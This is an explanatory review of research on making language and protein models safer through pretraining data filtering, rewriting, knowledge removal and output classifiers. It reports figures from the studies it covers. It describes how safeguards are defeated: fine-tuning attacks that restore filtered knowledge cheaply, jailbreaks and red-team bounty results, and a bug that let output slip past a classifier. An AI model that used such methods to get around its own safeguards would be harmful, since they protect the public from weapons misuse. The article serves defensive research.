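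The marked models could still be made to produce toxic text. When another language model repeatedly searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds. A marked model has also learned to write toxic text on request, so anyone who runs it on their own computer could get such text by starting the prompt with the "bad" marker.

Labels also reflect the classifier's biases. If a classifier scores a harmless post in African American English as toxic, deleting the post keeps the model from learning from it. Labelling the post as toxic lets the model learn to read the dialect but discourages the model from writing in it.

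The method does not require labelling all the training data. Korbak's team notes that Google later got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data.

### Rewriting toxic text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling. They used language models and a smaller classifier to give web pages a harm score from 0 to 5. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain why the content was sensitive. It turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons in the style of web articles. The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

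The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them all ordinary refusal training. Afterward, the standard model and the full safety-pretrained one both complied with almost no harmful requests. But developers and users often train models further, which can make them refuse less often, so the team trained the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

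| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply than training on the original text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. The filter was unusually strict, though, since it removed even pages with a score of 1. The training data in the later rows adds refusals and moral lessons as well as information about harmful subjects, so much of the improvement may come from practising refusal early.

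The method in the last row uses a marker that the team scattered through harmful pages. When the finished model writes, the software considers several possible continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. When the team introduced the marker only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as in the last row.

Rewriting takes more computation than deletion because a language model has to process every page. It can also lose facts. One original page describes a postcard of the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about a picture "from a long time ago", and the published excerpt mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. It explains why lynching was wrong but would not help a model answer a question about what happened.

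Most of the same researchers then studied the best time to introduce this material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until these were added, the models trained only on safe pages.

With ordinary text generation, the models that got the new material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe. After the mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. But when the software used the warning markers to choose words, including them from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

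The safe-only model also did worse on a trivia test, answering 6.0% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on the rewritten material from the start. The gap in average score across seven tests was much smaller, 36.1% against 37.2%.

A model that gets the new material later also gets less of it, so the study can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. In its results, more of the material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters too.

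### Unsafe images from safe training data

Experiments with image generators also show the limits of training only on safe material. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on sets of about eight million images, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. They tested each version with 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to produce unsafe images. The version trained on the most unsafe images produced unsafe results 26.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the version trained on none.

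Mistakes by the filter explain little of this. When the researchers kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, the rate fell to 13.6%. They think the model can combine safe parts, such as a person, a knife and a pool of red liquid, into an unsafe image. A text model could probably do something similar, since it can build an insult out of ordinary words.

Filtering still helped, mainly against people trying to misuse the model, and it did not measurably reduce image quality. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe regardless of the training data. Fine-tuning the model trained on the cleanest data on a small set of safe pictures then raised its rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 25.3%. Harmless training undid part of the protection, as it had in the language models trained on mathematics.

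### Why the text results differ

Welbl's team found that filtering made a model safer, while Maini's team found that it made one less safe. Both findings can be right because the teams measured different things at different points.

| Study | Parameters | What counted as harm | Treatment before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Toxic language | None, or an output filter |
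| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Toxic language | None |
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Toxic language | None, or late use of markers |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | Toxic language | Prompting, steering or post-training |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Obeying harmful requests | Refusal training, then mathematics |

A model that politely explains how to commit fraud would get a low toxicity score but fail Maini's test, while one that answers the same request with insults would get a high toxicity score but pass. Removing abusive pages could therefore make a model more polite but leave it with fewer examples of people objecting to harmful behaviour.

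Steering models after training can also reverse which one is less toxic. Li's model trained on clean data was less toxic than the one trained on some toxic text, but it was more toxic after the researchers steered both. A company that controls its model and steers every response might reasonably keep some toxic text in the training data, but a developer releasing an open-weight model has more reason to remove or rewrite that text.

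The studies also changed the data in different ways. Longpre's team deleted text without replacing it, Li's added toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text, and Maini's replaced harmful pages with newly written ones. Deleting text can make a model worse simply because it has less to train on, and replacing text can make it better because of the quality of the new pages.

All these models are tiny by current standards. A larger one might need a much smaller share of toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity, or might learn enough from pages that describe abuse without repeating it. Li and colleagues say that their 10% figure applies to the small model and dataset they used, and that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

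## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Making a nerve agent takes particular facts and procedures, and a model that has never read them would have to work them out. Developers who filter out this kind of text want the model to lack the capability even if an attacker gets past every other safeguard. By contrast, deleting abusive pages doesn't stop a model from being abusive, because it can write an insult using ordinary words.

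Refusal training and prompt filters are meant to suppress dangerous knowledge, but they leave it in the model. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that this suppression is fragile, as the many known jailbreaks show (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

The same researchers suggest why filtering might work for weapons knowledge even though it had worked poorly for toxic text. A model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist tendencies such as insulting people or complying with bad requests. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents could be enough to keep a model from learning it. The researchers also attacked the models from Maini's safety pretraining study and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain than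 the unfiltered ones. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two projects also used different filters, tests and model sizes.

Researchers in this field don't test models on real weapons instructions. Most use a stand-in, often WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

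### A blocklist and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. The team built and ran its biology filter in three steps:

1. A large language model read 24,453 biology documents related to the WMDP questions and drew up a blocklist of key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the training data without further review.
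3. A classifier could then read the remaining 8% and decide which to remove. The team had trained it on about 198,000 documents, including ordinary biology, so that it could learn to tell a general textbook from a worrying paper.

Most documents never reach the classifier, so the whole process took only a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier's recall was 98% but its precision was only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

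O'Brien's team used this pipeline to train models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from the web. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialised material. The team trained one model on data without a harm filter and the others on data with a "strong" or "weak" filter.

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 billion tokens | Blocklist alone, 8.42% of documents removed | The same |
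| Last 50 billion tokens | Blocklist alone, 9.36% removed | Blocklist and classifier, 4.96% removed |

The filters' names exaggerate the difference between them. They treat 4.4% of the documents differently in a stage that supplied one-eleventh of the training tokens, which is about 0.4% of all the training text if those documents were of average length. The blocklist also did most of the filtering for both models, because the classifier reviewed documents only for the final training stage of the weakly filtered model.

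The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so this result shows less knowledge than it seems to. The team built two harder tests. The first used only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

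### Retraining the filtered models

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the documents that had supplied the blocklist terms. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the documents. The paper reports that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods.

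The effect of filtering also lasted through harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but probably not the effect of filtering.

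Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, saying that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

The researchers think getting good training data might be the greater obstacle for an attacker. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and genuinely dangerous documents would be harder to collect. However, the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

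The team also tried to strengthen the protection by teaching a model false biology. They used a commercial model to rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the rewritten documents to the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the trained model's scores on the biology questions. The false documents may have taught it enough vocabulary to guess better.

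### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking had trouble using it even when it contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model therefore gave some protection against this, but every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

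This weakness matters more as models start to search the web themselves. *Deep Ignorance* replies that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, an attacker could find and read it without the model. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can find the papers and needs help understanding them, since people use these models to explain difficult papers.

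A company that runs its own model could make use of the weakness by training the model on filtered text and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted scientist is using it.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen and colleagues published their experiment with filtering weapons text at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew extra documents from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number.

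They summarise the result as a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability. In the underlying figures, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from counting only the accuracy above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

share of capability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because random guessing would score 25%. But the subtraction also makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

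The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge to remove, since it scored less than nine points above chance. The experiment shows that the filter removed some of it, but provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that could give an expert useful help. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss at the chosen threshold. Under stricter settings, performance declined first in natural science.

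A filter that scores well on test documents may not work well on real training data. On artificial test documents, the classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.96. The much smaller model scored 0.94. But when Chen and colleagues used the two together to filter real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The small classifier worked better alone. The test documents may not have resembled the web closely enough.

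The experiment leaves open whether the reduction would last, because Chen and colleagues did not retrain the filtered models on harmful text.

### Filtering single tokens

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a token filter, which is meant to keep the harmless text around a dangerous passage. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A neighbouring token then had to activate only one of them weakly, so the label could spread along a phrase such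 as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run over the whole training set.

They then applied the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads a medical token but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

The main result compares computing power. Rathi and Radford took the loss of each filtered model on medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

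slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a roughly 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering caused a roughly 30-fold slowdown. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

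The exact figure of 7,000 for the slowdown deserves some caution because it probably depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any that were trained. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When training text grows in proportion to a model's size, compute grows with the square of the size, so the smallest model would have used roughly 1/870 of the largest one's compute. A slowdown of 7,000 seems to lie outside that range.

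Other tests support the finding that the models had lost most of their medical knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. One model called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" when asked about them. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities barely changed, though token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which the slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers and compared them with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that makes a model's internal activity on a chosen topic resemble noise. To reach the unfiltered model's level, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model. The model with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one with document filtering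 needed one and a half times as many. So document filtering, the kind *Deep Ignorance* used, was only slightly more durable than unlearning in this experiment.

Token removal made refusal training easier, even though a model with no knowledge of a subject could have failed to recognise it. After a short course of this training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not start refusing ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused the two kinds of question at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That would not help it with finer distinctions, and the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

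Even the best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more labeling errors at random made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues took another approach to labelling errors. The model trains on the dangerous text, but the developer confines what it learns from it to a small set of parameters and deletes those afterwards. During training, each document updates different parameters depending on its label:

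| Label | Parameters the document changes |
|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Only the removable ones |
| Harmless | Only the others, with the removable ones switched off |
| Uncertain | All of them |

At the end of training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero. The rest of the model should still work, because it has been trained to work without them.

When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. This method handles missed documents better because, once the removable parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model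 knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained with either of two document filters. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same general knowledge took about 5% to 6% more compute.

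Retraining gave these results:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker had to supply roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the model would otherwise have trained on. But the models were far too small to answer WMDP questions usefully, and biology made up 3.7% of their training text, probably much more than dangerous material does in a real corpus.

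If the developer keeps the removable parameters, it has a second, more knowledgeable model from the same training run, which it could offer to approved scientists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this idea with a core model and separate topic modules. In one comparison, the core with its module continued a children's story by putting the boy aboard a spaceship, while the core alone wrote about a dancing broomstick.

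These methods have to run from the start of pretraining, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move dangerous knowledge within a model that has already learned it. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose parameters are partly divided into groups called experts. The developer trains a few designated experts only on dangerous text and the original experts only on harmless text, and can later remove the designated experts. The original experts should gradually lose the dangerous knowledge as they train without it. But the method freezes all the parameters that the experts share, so any dangerous knowledge stored there would stay.

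### Restoring a protein model for about $80

The least encouraging evidence on durability comes from models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, and scientists use it for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some have tried to make them safer by leaving viral proteins out of the training data.

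In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

The filter itself worked fairly well. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap grew with model size. From the smallest models to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations. This agrees with what Rathi and Radford found for text.

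Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, and every model recovered. The most expensive case, restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79. Retraining slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved their predictions for viral ones.

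These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm. The price also excludes the cost of finding the data, which would be low here because most of the relevant sequences are public.

### Why the verdicts on durability differ

*Deep Ignorance* calls its filtered models tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, though the two studies used similar amounts of retraining. The table compares the longest attack on the text models with the most compute-intensive recovery of a protein model. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, and some figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

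| | Text model | Protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens in pretraining | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Tokens in retraining | 305 million | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Compute for retraining | about 13 exaFLOP | 14 to 24 exaFLOP |
| Retraining as a share of pretraining compute | 0.06% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Cost of computing | about $50 | $47 to $79 |

The protein models needed more retraining than the text models received, in both tokens and compute. The teams reached different verdicts mainly because they judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien's team found that it lasted longer than other safeguards, which fail within a few hundred training steps. Maiwald's team asked whether an attacker could afford to undo it, and estimates that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data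 and knew how to use it.

The same problem affects any result that gives durability as a ratio. Retraining Shilov's model took seven times as many biology tokens as retraining the unlearned one, but the model was so small that this would have cost about a dollar at the prices Maiwald's team assumes.

Some of the difference may still be real. The protein researchers had plenty of the kind of data they had removed, and they trained their models on it. O'Brien's filters removed about 8% of the documents in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, but the attack used fewer than 25,000 documents. An attacker with more of the missing text might have done better. The form of the knowledge may matter too. A protein model has one task, and much of what it learns from other proteins could help it learn about viruses quickly. Biological facts in text may be less connected, so a language model would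 have to learn more of them one at a time.

It is also unclear whether larger models would be harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. Maiwald's team found the opposite when testing the prediction of viral sequences, where larger models had more lost performance to recover. The absolute cost could rise with size under either result. If the cost for protein models kept growing in proportion to their parameters, restoring one with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. Many organisations could afford that, though the estimate extrapolates far from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

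For public data such as protein sequences, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data an attacker would need for retraining. Their results offer some support for controlling the data. When they removed only some families of virus, the model's predictions for the other families barely worsened, but training on those other families did not make up for the missing data. An attacker would therefore need data on the particular viruses of interest.

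### How much legitimate biology is lost

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has said the company decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons, partly because it would remove useful biology. According to Wei, removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect. Making the models unhelpful for making such weapons would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research, and preferred classifiers on prompts and outputs because the company could update them.

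The explanation started a debate among AI safety researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt and O'Brien. O'Brien welcomed it but said it left out details needed to judge it, such as which tests Anthropic had used, how carefully it had built its filter and whether it had replaced the deleted text. In O'Brien's experience, replacing deleted text with extra general biology prevented most of the harm to legitimate knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* models scored nearly at random on WMDP but were not noticeably worse at school and college biology.

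Chen and colleagues' results partly support each side. Their filter had a small effect, as Wei says narrow filters do, but it did not measurably harm the model's performance in chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose.

The evidence from *Deep Ignorance* has a gap on the point the two sides dispute. The paper measured knowledge of legitimate biology with high-school and college questions from MMLU, a broad exam, but left out the exam's sections on virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the WMDP questions. Its general knowledge test left them out as well. A filtered model could therefore lose most of its knowledge of virology without either score showing it. Virologists would be the most likely to notice, and a college exam is a poor measure of how useful a model is to them.

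Another objection to filtering is that even a perfect filter would fail if the model could look up what it was missing. The developer would then need a safeguard to stop the model from using dangerous search results, and that safeguard might make the filter unnecessary. But safeguards sometimes fail, and a filter could make another safeguard more effective. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more chances to detect that reasoning.

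This argument assumes that the developer can monitor the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. O'Brien therefore considers filtering much more important for open-weight models. Wei was explaining a decision about models that Anthropic runs itself, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

For companies that run their own models, O'Brien suggests making two versions. Nearly everyone would use a model trained on filtered text. The company would further train a copy on the biology that was filtered out and offer it only to registered scientists. This would keep the knowledge available for research, but the company would have to decide who qualifies, and a biologist outside a recognised institution might struggle to get access.

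## Filtering what the model says

Anthropic decided against removing weapons-related biology from its training data. Instead, it relies heavily on classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers.

To build an output filter, a developer defines the categories, collects and labels examples, trains the classifier and chooses a threshold score. The developer must also decide what happens to responses above the threshold, and keep looking for mistakes once people are using the product.

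### Defining the categories

The classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a well-documented early example. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sorted unwanted text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided some of these categories by severity, so that a call to kill an ethnic group counted as worse than a claim that its members are dishonest. They also specified what the classifier should not flag, such as sex education and hate speech quoted in order to criticise it.

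When instructions are vague, labellers have to use their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels make the classifier harder to train. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions on the cases where labellers and auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Whether to allow a text can still depend on the product. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's rules, but a company selling a tool for novelists might want to allow it.

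A filter built around one set of definitions can do worse under another. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared their classifier with Jigsaw's Perspective API, using precision averaged over different levels of recall, where a perfect classifier scores 1. On hateful text labelled under OpenAI's rules, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On toxic comments labelled by Jigsaw, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93 and Perspective 0.98.

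### Finding examples of something rare

Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. At that rate, someone who labelled 10,000 random prompts would find about four examples.

To find more unwanted text for people to label, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. Some texts were still picked at random, while others had scored high in some category or close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts selected with active learning contained something unwanted, compared with 3.4% of random ones. People then labelled the texts, and OpenAI had earlier sent this kind of work to Kenya.

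Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write examples where there were too few real ones. These helped in rare categories when people checked them, but adding a much larger amount of generated text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

Generated text also helped correct false associations. An early version of the classifier confidently labelled the words "black women" as hateful, presumably because they appeared so often in hateful examples. The researchers wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with a group of people or a random object, such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people were hateful, so the classifier had to consider the subject and the insult together. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised its score on hate from 0.42 to 0.55. Some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

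For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as unwanted, to find harmless texts with the wrong label, and ten that the classifier rated as probably unwanted, to find harmful texts that the labellers had missed. A random sample would have been less useful because about 97% of random texts were harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as harmless would have agreed with an auditor about 97% of the time.

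Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

### Generating examples from written rules

OpenAI used generated text to fill gaps in a collection of real examples. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, made it the main source of harmful examples. Their method works like this:

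1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone to acquire restricted chemicals.
2. A model that has not learned to refuse writes requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known kinds of jailbreak.
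4. The developer trains a classifier on the results, together with ordinary harmless conversations that contractors have supplied.

The list of permitted content is as important as the list of prohibited content, because without examples of acceptable chemistry, the classifier might learn to flag any mention of a chemical.

A developer who learns of a new danger can add a rule and generate new examples within the same system, without waiting for users to supply them. The method should also spare people much of the reading that harmed the workers in Kenya. But the suspicious conversations a model writes may not resemble the ones people actually have.

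### Checking an answer before it is finished

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. A filter that checked only complete answers would either delay the whole answer or let the user read it before the check. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the answer.

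To teach it this, they took complete answers with known labels and penalised the classifier for wrong predictions at every point along the way:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + the sum, over every position t, of (error in predicting the label from the first t tokens)

The first part of the training objective continues to train the classifier on ordinary language prediction, and λ sets the weight of that part. The second part trains it to recognise a harmful answer early. Early estimates are bound to be uncertain, because a dangerous answer may begin with the same words as a harmless one.

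The software around a classifier can also fail. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would reliably extract answers to ten questions about weapons. One reported method seemed to work, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a single method that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

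### Why most flagged responses are harmless

An increase of 0.38 percentage points sounds small, but harmful responses are rarer still on most services. Suppose a service produces 10 million responses and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
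| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |

The filter catches nearly all the harmful responses, but for each one it catches, it also flags about 53 harmless ones.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful responses through. If it cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and recall to 80%, the filter would wrongly flag about 5,000 responses and miss 200 harmful ones. Whether that is better depends on the harm. A developer might accept missing 150 more insults to avoid interrupting 45,000 users, but probably wouldn't accept missing 150 more sets of weapons instructions.

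Anthropic deliberately accepts more false alarms for its most capable models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block. The margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was much larger than for any earlier model. At launch the company also blocked almost all questions about biology so that it could offer the model for other work without waiting weeks for a more precise filter.

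### Adding a second check

A developer can reduce false alarms without losing much recall by sending flagged responses to a better classifier instead of blocking them immediately. Suppose that, in the example above, this second classifier keeps the flag on 98% of the harmful responses it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

Since the first filter no longer blocks anything by itself, the developer can also lower its threshold. The last column of the table assumes that this raises the first filter's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 10%.

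| | One filter | Same filter, then second check | Looser filter, then second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sent to second check | 0 | 50,945 | 1,000,890 |
| Harmful responses caught | 950 | 931 | 970 |
| Harmful responses missed | 50 | 69 | 30 |
| Harmless responses blocked | 49,995 | about 1,000 | about 20,000 |

With the original first filter, the second check removes 98% of the false alarms but misses 19 more harmful responses. With the looser first filter, the system raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer harmful responses than a single filter, although the second classifier has to process a tenth of the traffic. These gains depend on the two classifiers making different mistakes, because the second check can't correct a false alarm if both classifiers flag the same innocent phrase.

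Anthropic's later system uses a small classifier to select which exchanges a larger one checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one version in which the small classifier ran on all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times as large. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it ran on every exchange.

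They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one token, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes a when it generates text, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. In the final system, the probe screens everything, and a second stage combines it with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two detect different things, which makes the classifier useful as a second check.

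The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude's traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The separate classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's computation.

Even flagging 0.05% of responses would mean 5,000 flags in every 10 million. If 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, as in the example, only 1,000 of the 10 million would be harmful, so at least 4,000 of the flags would be wrong. Anthropic does not publish the true share of harmful requests, so outsiders can't calculate the filter's precision.

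The newer classifiers also read the request and the answer together. "Twice a day is fine" could be advice about brushing teeth or about taking a dangerous dose of a drug, depending on the question. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the first of these classifiers, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a 2.2-fold improvement, but the older rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together. Attackers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, where the older rate would have produced about 19, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

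### What happens after a flag

A developer can block a flagged response, replace it or refer it to someone. When a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model, the software tells the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

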